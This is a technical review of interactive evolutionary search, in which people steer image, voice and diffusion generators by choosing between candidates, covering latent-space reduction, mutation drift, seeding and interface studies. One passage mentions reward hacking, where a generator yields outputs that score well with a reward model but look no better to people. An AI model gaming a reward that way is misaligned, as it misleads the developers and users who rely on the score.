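# Steering a generative model with pairwise human choices: interactive evolutionary search and its limits

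## How a person's choices can replace a computed score

Interactive evolutionary computation is a family of search methods in which a program proposes variations, a person picks the ones they prefer, and the program generates new variations from those picks. It began in the 1980s with insect-like line drawings, and artists and engineers adopted it over the following decade. Since 2017, researchers have also used it to steer generative models, the neural networks that produce images and voices. The person doesn't need technical vocabulary or an understanding of the network. They compare two faces or two voices and choose the one closer to what they have in mind.

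### Settings nobody can read

A generative model learns from a collection of examples and produces new items of the same sort. In statistical terms, it captures the probability distribution behind the examples, so that its outputs follow a similar one (Correia, Baeta and Martins, 2024, *Evolutionary Generative Models*). The output depends on the model's *settings*, the numbers it receives as input. In an image generator, these are often a latent vector, a list of a few dozen to many thousands of numbers. In a speech synthesiser, they may be a speaker embedding, the list that fixes the timbre of the voice. All the settings that a trained model accepts make up its *latent space*, in which nearby points usually give similar outputs. A *candidate* is one set of settings together with the output it produces. The *target* is the output the person wants, which may be a picture in front of them,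 a memory, or something they have only imagined.

It can be hard to reach a target by typing in settings, because the user may not know what each setting does. Mertes, Withanage Don and colleagues (2024), in *VoiceX*, worked with a synthesiser whose speaker embedding has 256 numbers. Their effects were determined by training, not chosen by an engineer, and no number is labelled "older" or "hoarse". Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, described the same problem in simpler graphics programs, comparing them to an array of knobs. Each knob the programmer adds makes it harder for the user to predict what a combination will do.

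*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) reports a comparison in which subjects adjusted three lights on a computer-drawn woman to create a particular impression, either by hand or by interactive search. The search gave experienced designers no significant help, but it did help people with little or no experience. The designers could presumably already translate an impression into positions and brightnesses. Nobody can translate one into 256 unlabelled numbers, so everyone faces that task as the inexperienced subjects faced the lights.

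*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a gap between the image a user has in mind and the best image that user can get by writing prompts. It also notes that people struggle to put a number on how far off an image is, and find it easier to compare two or more images. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) explains that choosing has an advantage because people can recognise the right picture more easily than they can describe it. That system used picture choices to improve a text prompt, so its results support using choices to supplement words but do not show that choices can replace them.

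### Evolution with a score, and without one

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm works on many candidates at once, called a *population*. The textbook chapter *The Basics* uses the example of a robot learning to fetch a ball. *Seeding* creates the first population, which can be a batch of random fetching attempts. A fitness function then scores each attempt by how close the robot came to the ball, and the attempts with better scores become parents. *Crossover* makes a child by combining the settings of two or more parents, so (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.5) might yield (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). *Mutation* changes settings at random. In Sims's version, every setting is a number between 0 and 1 and typically has a 20% chance of moving by up to 0.4 in either direction, a much higher mutation rate than in nature.

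The children replace some or all of the old population, completing one *generation*. Many algorithms add *elitism*, which carries the best candidate so far into the next generation unchanged. The cycle repeats until a score is good enough or time runs out. The program needs only an evaluation of each candidate, not a formula for which direction is better.

Candidates are hard to score when the target is in someone's mind, because no one can write a function that measures closeness to a remembered face. Takagi defines interactive evolutionary computation as evolutionary search in which a human user replaces the fitness function. He contrasts it with the more common approach of building a model of human judgement to score candidates, and considers personal preference too difficult to model perfectly.

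That alternative is easier to try now than it was in 2001. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026) replaced the human chooser with a vision-language model, a network that processes both pictures and text, and had it judge simulated creatures by words such as "weirdly", "solemnly" and "adorably". In the first generation, the model's pairwise choices agreed only weakly with people's, and agreement was weakest for "adorably". Part of the disagreement may arise because people differ from one another and their own choices change from day to day. By the 20th generation, the populations chosen by the model and by people had narrowed to about the same level of variety, but this is little evidence that the same creatures survived in both.

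When a person replaces the computed score, the search has to be small. Genetic algorithms with a computed score usually hold 100 to 1,000 candidates or more, while Sims held 20 to 40 and picked one or two as parents. People also tire, and Takagi gives 10 or 20 generations as the usual limit. Researchers often assume that a person attaches a hidden value, a *utility*, to every candidate. Scoring candidates honestly would reveal their utilities, whereas choosing between two reveals only which has the higher one. But Takagi notes that the search only has to reach a region, not a single point, because outputs that the person cannot tell apart are equally good.

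### Three rounds by hand

The smallest working version of the search uses two candidates, one choice and one mutation at a time. Suppose that a voice generator has only two settings, each between 0 and 1, and that the voice a person is imagining is at (0.70, 0.30). Neither the person nor the program has these numbers. A *round* is one screen of candidates and the person's answer to it. Here, each round also completes a generation.

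| Round | Voices on offer | Distance from the target | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.20, 0.80) and B (0.50, 0.60) | A 0.71, B 0.36 | B |
| 2 | B (0.50, 0.60) and C (0.60, 0.45) | B 0.36, C 0.18 | C |
| 3 | C (0.60, 0.45) and D (0.48, 0.50) | C 0.18, D 0.30 | C |

The person hears A and B and prefers B. The program keeps B and adds a random step of (+0.10, −0.15) to it, which gives C. The person prefers C. The next random step, (−0.12, +0.05), gives D, which is farther from the target, so the person stays with C. After three choices, the search has moved from a voice 0.71 away from the target to one 0.18 away. The program doesn't receive these distances, only which of two buttons the person pressed in each round.

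Round 3 produced no improvement, but elitism retained C. Such rounds become more common as the search gets closer to the target. A step of length 0.18 in a random direction ends nearer the target about 42% of the time from B, but only a third of the time from C. The example also assumes that the person always picks the nearer voice, which favors the method.

VoiceX runs this loop on real speech, using a compressed form of the 256 numbers. The user first chooses between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female voice. The preferred voice stays for the next round, where it is paired with a mutation of itself 80% of the time and a completely random voice the other 20%. The random voices keep the search from settling around the first passable result.

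### From biomorphs to trained generators

Evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the program that started the field for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, to show readers how small changes accumulate under selection. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, he recalls that nine numeric genes controlled the growth of a branching figure he called a biomorph. The screen showed a parent surrounded by fourteen offspring, each with a gene slightly increased or decreased, and the user clicked on one to make it the next parent. The program had no target, so Dawkins bred whatever caught his eye and arrived at shapes like insects and flowers. When he raised the number of genes to sixteen, adding some for body segments and symmetry, he could breed forms that the original nine could not produce.

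Sims applied the method to computer graphics. He grew three-dimensional plants from 21 numbers and let the user mate two plants that each had a good feature. For images, he replaced the fixed list of numbers with mathematical expressions. Mutations could lengthen these expressions, so the space of possible pictures had no set boundary. He thought the small population was little sacrifice, because there is no single best picture when pictures are judged by human taste.

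By the time of Takagi's survey, there were about 250 papers on interactive evolutionary search. Of these, 42 were about graphic art and animation, 29 about industrial design, and 14 about fitting hearing aids. The purpose had changed as well as the subject, because a person with a new hearing aid needs a particular result and Dawkins did not.

Picbreeder, a website that researchers at the University of Central Florida presented in 2008, returned to open exploration on a large scale. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe its main feature, branching, which let users continue breeding from images that others had published, so no single user had to keep going for long. By 2011, users had published over 7,000 images, after more than 140,000 generations in total. They started from abstract shapes, and the textbook chapter *Interactive Neuroevolution* lists faces, animals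 and landscapes among what they eventually found.

Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2017) argued in *Deep Interactive Evolutionary Computation* that Picbreeder and similar systems do not let people express a specific idea they start with, because the image representations are too complex and the person's time is too short. They therefore shrank the search space before the search began. They used photographs of faces to train a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They then evolved the 20 numbers that the first network takes as input. Nearly every set of these numbers produces something like a face, so the person does not have to use choices to get rid of abstract blobs.

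*Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) explains more fully why breeding works in a space that no one designed for it. Training makes a generator's output vary smoothly, so two similar lists of numbers very likely produce similar images, and a list midway between two that are not too far apart tends to produce an image with qualities of both. Mutation therefore tends to produce variations on an image, and crossover tends to combine features of its parents. Sixteen volunteers tried to recreate a shoe and a face, and rated their success at an average of 3.8 out of 5 for the shoe and 2.2 for the face. People judge faces more strictly, so the lower score is hard to attribute to the algorithm alone.

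Schrum, Gutierrez and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied the idea to video-game levels, reasoning that computed scores have trouble capturing what players find appealing. Diffusion models, which now make most generated images, fit the scheme less well. They start from random noise and remove it in many steps, and some add fresh noise along the way. *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) reports that this added noise shapes the picture more than the starting noise does, so it treats the whole noise sequence as the settings and makes children by blending two parents' sequences. One population takes 40 to 50 seconds to generate on a graphics processor. Only the researchers themselves have used it so far, so the experiment shows that the loop runs, but not yet that it helps other people get the images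 they want.

### One person's settings or everybody's model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a better-known procedure that developers use to train chatbots and some image generators, is easy to confuse with choice-guided search because in both, a person picks between two outputs. In human-feedback training, a developer collects comparisons from many people and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the generator's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, so that its outputs get higher predicted rewards. Everyone who uses the model afterwards gets the changed version. Choice-guided search leaves the weights alone and changes only the settings for one person, who ends up with a short list of numbers.

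*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* argues for using one person's choices, though its method picks comparisons with a statistical model instead of breeding candidates. Its results fit the user who made the choices, and it needs no prior training on large datasets. It also avoids reward hacking, in which a generator produces outputs that score well with the reward model but look no better to people. Pooling several people's choices has drawbacks even without a reward model. Secretan and colleagues observe that when several people steer one search by vote, their tastes often conflict and the result is mediocre. Mertes and colleagues similarly note that group methods for creating voices produce generic prototypes.

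An advantage of training is that it only has to be done once, whereas each new person has to start the search again from the first pair. Searching also doesn't expand what the model can make. Bontrager and colleagues had to train separate generators for faces, shoes and chairs, and no series of choices in the shoe generator leads to a chair.

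## Choosing the settings to search and the first candidates

Before anyone makes a choice, the designer of a search has to decide which settings the program may change and what values they start from. Both decisions limit what the person can reach, because choices cannot alter a fixed setting and starting far from the target uses up rounds.

### From two numbers to a million

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhou, Atmaja and Sakti, 2026) uses one of the smallest spaces, with only two settings. Listeners adjust the emotion in synthetic speech by changing arousal, which runs from calm to agitated, and valence, from unpleasant to pleasant. A trained network expands these two values into the much longer list of emotion features that the speech generator needs, and the rest of the generator stays the same. Listeners can look for their own version of "sad" but can't change who is speaking.

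Mertes and colleagues change the speaker instead, searching 10 numbers that stand in for the 256 in the speaker embedding. Bontrager and colleagues trained their own generator, so they could choose the size of its latent space. They used only 20 latent variables, citing tests on another adversarial network in which the number of latent variables did not noticeably affect the variety of the images.

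Psychologists have worked with many more settings. Binetti, Roubtsova and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic algorithms reveal profound individual differences in emotion recognition*, asked people to breed the expression they associated with happiness, fear, anger or sadness on a realistic computer-drawn face. The face has 149 controls, which roughly follow the actions of facial muscles, but only 46 can move independently. Murray, Binetti and colleagues (2024), in *Expression perceptive fields explain individual differences in the recognition of facial emotions*, used the same tool and counted 41 core controls, leaving out those for symmetry, head position and gaze.

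With a diffusion model, a user can search the noise sequence or the prompt embedding. The noise sequence in *Diffusion Crossover* has 1,000 steps and comes to about a million numbers for a 32-by-32-pixel handwritten digit. The prompt embedding is the set of numbers that a text encoder produces from the user's words. Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2023) searched this space in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*. They observed that small changes to the embedding make small changes to the picture's content and style, so a user can adjust the picture much more finely than by rewording the prompt.

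A space with more settings contains more targets, but the same number of choices locates a target in it less precisely. A choice between two candidates gives the program at most one bit of information, so 20 choices can distinguish at most 2²⁰ possibilities, about a million. That is enough to fix each of two settings to one part in a thousand, but with 20 settings it is enough only to tell whether each is high or low. A search through a million noise values can work only because the program blends the parents' noise as a whole instead of settling each value separately.

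### Principal component analysis and what it drops

Principal component analysis is a common way to replace a long list of settings with a short one. It works because the settings of a trained model tend to vary together. If two numbers in a speaker embedding rise and fall together across all the speakers, one number giving the position along their shared line can replace both with little loss of information.

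In *SwipeGANSpace*, Nakashima, Yang and Baba (2024) applied the method to StyleGAN, an image generator with an internal list of 512 numbers that controls how a face looks. They sampled many random inputs and recorded the 512 numbers each one produced, which gives a cloud of points around an average. The first principal component is the direction in which this cloud is widest. The second is the widest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They kept the first 4, 8 or 16 components, so a candidate needs only one number for each. To turn a candidate into an image, the program multiplies each number by its direction, adds the results to the average, and passes the resulting 512 numbers to the generator.

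Let μ be the average and the columns of W be the kept directions, each of length 1. The program reduces a full list z to y = Wᵀ(z − μ) and rebuilds it as ẑ = μ + Wy. Any part of z − μ at right angles to all the kept directions is lost, and no series of choices can recover it.

The share of the variance held by the kept components, p, indicates how much is lost by dropping the rest. For a target drawn from the same cloud, the root-mean-square distance to the nearest reachable point is √(1 − p) times the root-mean-square distance to the average. *Personalized Voice Synthesis through Human-in-the-Loop Coordinate Descent* (2024) reports that 16 components hold just over 75% of the variance in a 192-number speaker embedding, computed from 2,293 speakers. A search over those components therefore still leaves about half the distance between the average and a typical voice. But the researchers noticed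 that listeners couldn't hear the differences made by components after the 16th, so the loss didn't seem to matter.

Variance could also understate how noticeable a feature is. A rasp that only two or three speakers in the training set have would add little to the total variance, though anyone would notice its absence. This is a concern for the VoiceX search, whose components came from an earlier analysis of just 110 speakers. That many points can define at most 109 directions, so the analysis had no information about most of the 256 dimensions. Mertes and colleagues don't report how much variance their ten components account for.

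The facial controls are hard to reduce to a few components. Binetti and colleagues found that the first 3 components of the expressions people finally settled on accounted for 21% of the variance, and the first 10 for 46%. Murray and colleagues pooled all 55,241 expressions that people had selected along the way, put the 41 controls on a common scale, and found that 10 components accounted for 33%. That figure would have been about 24% if the controls had been completely unrelated, so the controls shared little movement that a search could exploit. Both groups used the components only to analyse the results, and participants searched with the full set of controls. If the search had been confined to those ten components, the nearest reachable face would typically have been about 80% as far from a selected expression as the average face was.

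Keeping more components therefore widens the range of outputs the search can reach but makes the search harder. Nakashima and colleagues argue for a large subspace because it preserves what the generator can produce, and they designed their search method to handle one. But their simulation can't show how much range a small subspace loses, because they drew the ten target faces from the search space itself.

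Components also don't necessarily match the traits people listen for. In the embeddings built for *Personalized Voice Synthesis through Human-in-the-Loop Coordinate Descent*, the first few components mainly changed pitch. In those of VITS, the synthesiser VoiceX uses, most components changed pitch together with other qualities of the voice. This mismatch would be a serious fault in a panel of sliders, but it matters less when people only compare whole voices. Even then, someone who wants the same voice slightly lower will have to reject candidates that get the pitch right but spoil something else.

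### When mutation leaves the trained region

A generator is reliable only for inputs like those it received in training. Even when the search covers fewer settings, repeated mutation can move a candidate far from those inputs.

In training, Bontrager and colleagues drew each of the 20 latent variables from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The length of the resulting list (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is typically √20, about 4.5, and 95% of draws have a length between 3.1 and 5.8. Mutation happens half the time and adds a second list of normal values, whose standard deviation the user sets between 0 and 1 with a slider. Because the variances of independent steps add up, ten generations with the slider at its maximum raise the variance of each variable from 1 to 1 + 10 × ½ × 1 = 6, and the typical length to √(20 × 6), about 11. Fewer than one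 in a thousand trillion training draws would be that long. With the slider at its midpoint, the typical length reaches only about 6.7. This calculation does not include the user's choices, which may slow the drift if the user rejects damaged pictures.

Bontrager and colleagues thought this mismatch was probably why pictures picked up more artifacts the longer people evolved them. They attributed the mismatch to both mutation and crossover. But their crossover copies each variable from one parent or the other, which leaves the typical vector length unchanged, so mutation is probably the main cause.

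Averaging two parents causes the opposite problem. The midpoint between two unrelated lists of 20 values has a length of about 3.2, at the short end of the lengths used to train the generator. The error gets worse for lists with more values, because their lengths vary less in proportion. At each step, the noise for a 32-by-32 digit has 1,024 values, and its length is nearly always within 2 of 32, but the midpoint of two such lists has a length of about 23.

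Rescaling corrects both errors by multiplying the whole list by the factor that restores its proper length. For example, a list whose length has grown to 11 is multiplied by about 0.41. A gentler version divides the list by √(1 + s²) after each mutation with standard deviation s. This returns the variables to their original distribution and preserves the natural spread of lengths.

Spherical interpolation prevents the shortening in the first place by moving along an arc from one parent to the other instead of along a straight line. For parents a and b with an angle θ between them, the point a fraction λ of the way along is

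z(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] a + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] b.

Two long random lists are nearly always close to right angles. At 90 degrees, the child halfway along the arc gets 0.71 of each parent and has the same length as they do, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5 of each. A rescaled average gives the same halfway point, but the two methods differ elsewhere. A quarter of the way along, the arc has turned 22.5 degrees and the rescaled line only about 18, so equal steps on the line make bigger changes near the middle. Deckers and colleagues preferred the arc for this reason.

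They also needed correction, because Stable Diffusion produces corrupted pictures when a prompt embedding's length falls outside a certain range. As a further safeguard, the program varies a candidate by encoding random strings of letters and digits and moving the current embedding partway toward one of them. It then moves the result partway back toward the embedding of the original prompt plus a randomly chosen style phrase. Each candidate therefore lies between embeddings that the text encoder produces, and the return step keeps the picture from losing its subject.

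Other systems avoid drift by design. In *Diffusion Crossover*, the children use a blend of their parents' noise for the early steps and newly drawn noise for the rest. The new noise acts as mutation and always has the right distribution. The face tool described by Murray and colleagues keeps every control between 0 and 1, mutates a control by drawing a new value from that range, and adjusts combinations of controls to keep them realistic.

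Drift doesn't always cause audible damage. Mertes and colleagues put no limits on the values in VoiceX, and users rated the quality of their finished voices at 4.32 out of 5, close to the 4.38 to 4.43 that the VITS paper reported for unmodified voices. However, the VoiceX users were rating voices they had chosen themselves, and different listeners gave the VITS ratings. Rescaling is still a sensible precaution, since it takes one line of code.

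### Images that could not be bred a second time

A search may be unable to find its target even when the space contains it. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six images that Picbreeder users had bred and tried to breed them again with the same software. Picbreeder's settings are a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its brightness. Mutation can change the strength of the network's connections and add new parts, so the number of settings isn't fixed.

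A computed score replaced the human user. It measured how closely each candidate matched the target pixel by pixel, including the contrast between neighbouring pixels. Each run had a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15 and could continue for 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations when people first bred it | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
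| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

People reached the skull after about 1,100 candidates, counting 15 in each of 74 generations. The automated runs each tried 4.5 million candidates without reaching it. Even the runs that succeeded on other images produced bloated networks. The original network for the simple pattern needed 6 functions and 5 connections, while the new versions averaged about 20 and 23.

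Woolley and Stanley explain the failure by looking at the target skull's ancestors, which resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People kept these images because they were attractive, but selecting for resemblance to a skull would have eliminated them. They argue that a better measure of resemblance would therefore make the search worse. The networks also become bloated because the score rewards small local repairs, each of which adds a piece to the network.

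This result doesn't directly apply to a person with a target in mind, because no person took part in the new runs. Someone looking for a skull might see promise in two dark hollows that a pixel score wouldn't reward. The comparison also starts from images that had already turned up. Picbreeder users bred thousands of pictures, and one of them becoming a skull in 74 generations doesn't mean that skulls are easy to find. Woolley and Stanley accept that the skull appeared only once, but reply that Picbreeder's real achievement is to produce interesting images regularly. They add that users who arrive with a specific target often find the site frustrating, which suggests that human judgment doesn't solve the problem of finding a chosen target.

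The choice of which settings to search can greatly affect how long the search takes. In a preliminary test, Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network for the simple pattern and evolved only its five connection strengths. Of 20 runs, 19 succeeded, in a median of 135 generations. When the network's structure also had to evolve, 14 runs succeeded, in a median of 965 generations.

Later work supports this. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, reporting that evolution toward a single Picbreeder target fails, rewarding variety along the way helps, and gradient descent on a network of fixed structure works well. Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every connection at once, which a person's choice between two pictures can't do. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues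 (2025) used it to train a network that draws exactly the same skull as one evolved on Picbreeder. The evolved network has parts that correspond to features of the picture, so changing a connection tends to give a sensible variation, but the trained network is disorganised inside and its variations are much less useful.

For choice-guided search to work, then, some setting must produce the target, and candidates that look closer to the target must also be better parents. Trained image generators usually meet the second condition better than Picbreeder's networks, because the list of settings has a fixed length and similar lists give similar pictures, but they may not meet it fully. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models share the disorganisation, and give the example of an image generator in which the neurons that change hair colour also change the foliage in the background. Their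 evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture, so for large generators this is still a hypothesis.

### Where the first candidates come from

The simplest way to choose the first candidates is to draw them at random. Bontrager and colleagues began with 20, while the face studies and *Diffusion Crossover* each began with 10. Drawing from the distribution used in training guarantees normal-looking outputs, but a small random sample often leaves large gaps. For example, if four points are placed at random in a square, each quarter gets exactly one point only about 9% of the time.

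A Sobol sequence is a fixed series of points that fill such gaps. Its first four points in a square are (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), one in each quarter, and later points go into the spaces that remain. For latent variables with a normal distribution, the program shifts the points off the edges, where the converted values would be infinite, and then converts each coordinate to the value that has that fraction of the distribution below it. Spreading points evenly helps most when there are few settings. Splitting each of 10 settings into high and low makes 1,024 regions, and splitting 20 makes more than a million, so a screen of 20 candidates leaves nearly all the regions empty wherever the program places them. To spread out their options, Deckers and colleagues generated many random prompt embeddings and kept a few that differed from one another as much as possible.

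A designer who knows which distinction matters most to people can make it the first choice. In the *VoiceMe* (2022) experiment, people started from random voices and fitted them to pictures of faces. Average pitch began at about the same level for male and female faces, then separated until each group of voices was in the usual range for that sex. Participants had therefore spent some of their early rounds on a distinction that a designer could have predicted. VoiceX avoids this by starting with a choice between a male and a female voice. The *VoiceMe* voices also differed less between pictures of the same person than between different people of the same sex, so later choices were capturing more than sex.

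Starting from words can take the search much further before the first choice. Deckers and colleagues start from the embedding of the user's prompt, so the first picture already has roughly the right subject. Eight people made a picture to fit a description, once with this method and once by ordinary prompt writing, with 20 iterations for each. Six preferred the picture they had made by choosing. If the methods were equally good, six or more of the eight would do so about 14% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. People's ratings of the two methods' results also changed when the researchers changed the noise seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, so it makes sense to save the seed with any good embedding found this way.

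Picbreeder users can branch, which means starting from an image that someone else evolved. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) notes that the users behind a single long line of descent may have had different strategies and motivations. According to Earle and colleagues, the home page showed eight images in each of several categories, such as the top-rated, the latest and the most often branched. The best starting image may not resemble the result. One lineage they reconstruct runs from a face to an eye, then to a frog and then to a car. Branching therefore suits someone who is exploring, but gives little guidance to someone who wants a car and has only faces to start from.

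If the first screen contains nothing useful, the program can offer another. Murray and colleagues let participants restart if none of the ten opening faces showed the emotion they wanted. Without this option, a person has to choose one of ten wrong faces as the best match, and the program then breeds from it.

### What the best of twenty is worth

A random first screen becomes less useful as the number of settings grows. Suppose the target and all the candidates are independent draws from a normal distribution with d settings, each with standard deviation 1. The difference between the target and a candidate then has variance 2 in every setting, so their squared distance is twice a sum of d squared standard normal variables (a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom). This squared distance has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). The ratio of standard deviation to mean is √(2/d), which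 is 100% for 2 settings, 45% for 10 and 32% for 20. With more settings, nearly all candidates are about equally far from the target, so the closest one has less of an advantage.

The table gives average distances and accounts for all 20 candidates having the same target. The last column is for a single candidate at the centre of the space, where every setting is zero.

| Settings | One random candidate | Best of 20 | Reduction | Candidate at the centre |
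|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 73% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 35% | 3.1 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 25% | 4.4 |

With two settings, picking the closest of 20 random candidates removes most of the distance to the target. With 20 settings, it removes a quarter of the distance, and a bigger screen hardly helps, since ten candidates would already remove about 21%. The program would have to draw more than 10,000 candidates for an even chance that one lands within half the usual distance of a typical target. This is why a written prompt or a large archive of earlier results can help far more than a random screen.

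In 20 dimensions, the candidate at the centre is closer to the target on average than the best of 20 random ones. It is still a doubtful starting point, because its vector of settings has length zero, much shorter than those typically used to train the generator, and a single candidate gives the person nothing to choose between. Distance between settings isn't the same as how different two outputs look or sound, so the closer candidate may not seem more like the target. The calculation also assumes that the person can pick out the nearest candidate without error.

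### How a seed can trap the search

A seed that shortens the search for most people can lengthen it for someone with an unusual target. A VoiceX user who imagines an androgynous voice must first choose between two poor matches, and the first mutations then stay near the one they picked. A text prompt can restrict the search even more, because the method of Deckers and colleagues moves every new option back toward the original words, even if those words were wrong.

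Breeding by averaging also limits how far the search can move from the first candidates selected. Zhou and colleagues make each child a weighted average of the selected parents, plus a random shift in each emotion coordinate of at most 0.20, a maximum that falls by 10% each generation. Their participants typically finished within three rounds, which allows two rounds of breeding. By then, no candidate can be more than 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38 beyond the range of the first selection in either coordinate. Someone whose idea of "sleepy" lies farther out will need more rounds or have to accept a weaker match.

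The usual protection is to keep adding random candidates, as VoiceX does. Bontrager and colleagues add at least two to each population of 20, and the face tool adds four to each ten. The idealised model above shows when this can work. Suppose the search has reached half the usual distance from a typical target. With 2 settings, a new random candidate is closer than the current best about one time in six. The chance falls to about one in 260 with 10 settings and one in 16,000 with 20. In a large space, random candidates can help a person recover from a bad start in the first few rounds. After that they almost never beat the current best, so a person who has settled near the wrong face will usually do better to restart than to wait for a good random candidate.

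## What to show and what to ask in each round

Once the first candidates exist, the designer has to decide how many to show on each screen and what kind of answer to accept. The table lists the usual formats, using sets of four and twenty candidates as examples.

| Format | What the person must do | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rate one output | Judge it against a standard held in memory | A score for that output |
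| Choose between two | Compare them once | Which of the two is better |
| Pick the best of four | Find a favourite and ignore the rest | The favourite beats each of the other three |
| Pick three of twenty | Scan them all and decide where to stop | Each pick beats each of the other 17, with no order inside either group |
| Rank four | Put even the bad ones in order | The order within all six possible pairs |
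| Rank four with distances | Rank them and judge how far apart they are | The same order, plus the rough size of each gap |
| Move a slider | Try many positions | The best blend of the outputs it connects |

A rating gives the program a number it can reuse in later rounds, but the person's scale may drift. Someone who gives the first voice 70 out of 100 may give the same voice 40 after hearing several better ones. In *The Design Space of Opinion Measurement Interfaces*, Nobarany, Oram and colleagues sort interfaces partly by whether they ask for absolute ratings or relative rankings, and partly by how much they show of a person's earlier answers. Seeing those answers could remind the person what a 70 sounded like.

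A breeding program may not need a full ranking. It needs parents, which the person can supply by picking three of twenty candidates. Ranking all twenty makes the person spend time ordering even the two worst, which the program will discard anyway.

Ranking with distances combines rating and ranking. *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (Ou, Mayer and Butz, 2023) uses a version for 3D models that shows four models, which the person can rotate and zoom together. The person drags a block for each model into one of several rating regions. Two models can share a region, and an empty region between two models marks a larger gap.

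A slider lets the person make a candidate that wasn't on the screen. In *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search*, Chong, Shen and colleagues (2019) gave people four faces, each with a slider. With the sliders at s₁ to s₄, face i gets the weight aᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄). The program generates a face from a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + a₃z₃ + a₄z₄, where each z is one face's list of settings. Sliders at 2, 1, 1 and 0 give weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. When the person presses "next", the program treats the blend on the screen as their choice over the four originals and learns nothing from the blends they tried before it.

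More sliders make each round slower. Three participants spent an average of 17.2 seconds on a round with one slider and 53.4 seconds on a round with four sliders. In another comparison, Chong and colleagues had four people do 15 rounds with one slider and 4 rounds with four sliders. At those speeds, the total times would be similar, about 4.3 and 3.6 minutes. Sliders also need a generator that can redraw the output as the person drags, and the method in *Diffusion Crossover* is far too slow for that.

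### Ties and "I don't know"

A *forced choice* gives the person only two buttons, one for each output. Someone who likes both equally has to pick one at random, and the program records a preference that doesn't exist. A "same quality" button lets the person report a tie. An "I don't know" button is for when the person can't decide how the two compare, perhaps because one voice has the right pitch and the other sounds the right age.

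A tie is evidence that two candidates have similar utility, so a breeding program can keep both as parents. "I don't know" gives no such evidence, so the program should usually show something else. In a simple breeding search, forcing a choice when the candidates are truly tied does little harm, because either would be about equally good as a parent. It can do more harm if the program uses the answer to choose a search direction.

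### Six interfaces and 360 people

Ou, Mayer and colleagues compared six interfaces in one experiment in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, written in 2022 and posted in October 2026. They collected data from 635 people online and kept 360 after checking for hasty or inconsistent responses. Half of the 360 steered a text summariser with four settings, including two that controlled length. The other half adjusted the colours of photos with five settings, such as brightness and tint. Each person used one interface for three articles or three photos, so 30 people used each interface in each task.

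In two of the interfaces, people rated outputs, either one at a time or four at once. In another, they chose between two outputs and could mark a tie. In the other three, they ranked four outputs without ties, with ties, or with ties and distances. All six had an "I don't know" option.

The first four rounds showed settings from a Sobol sequence. From the fifth round, a Bayesian optimiser chose the settings by fitting a statistical model to the answers so far. From that round on, participants could stop whenever they were satisfied, and the search ended after at most 20 rounds.

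Rating one output at a time did worst. In both tasks, it took more rounds than choosing between two. Rating one photo also took longer than choosing between two, and rating one summary took about as long as choosing between two.

Pairs and ranking with distances were much closer. The figures below, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical models, are for a typical participant working on one article or photo.

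| | Text, pairs | Text, ranking with distances | Photos, pairs | Photos, ranking with distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per round | 40 | 67 | 7 | 22 |
| Rounds | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Ties | 1.8 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| "I don't know" answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Satisfaction out of 100 | 69 | 65 | 58 | 60 |

Multiplying the time per round by the number of rounds gives about 4.6 minutes per article with pairs and 7.4 with ranking, and about 1.1 and 3.3 minutes per photo. But the longer ranking rounds also show more new outputs. Once the optimiser takes over, every screen includes the best candidate so far, so a pair contains one new output and a set of four contains three. Each new photo therefore takes about 7 seconds with either format, while each new text takes 40 seconds with pairs and 22 with ranking.

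Ranking four outputs produced more ties partly because it involves more pairs. Four outputs make six pairs, so seven ties in 6.7 rounds is about one tie for every six pairs. In the text task, people choosing between two outputs reported ties more often than that, about once in four rounds. In the photo task, ranking produced more ties even per pair, 17% against 6% for choosing between two.

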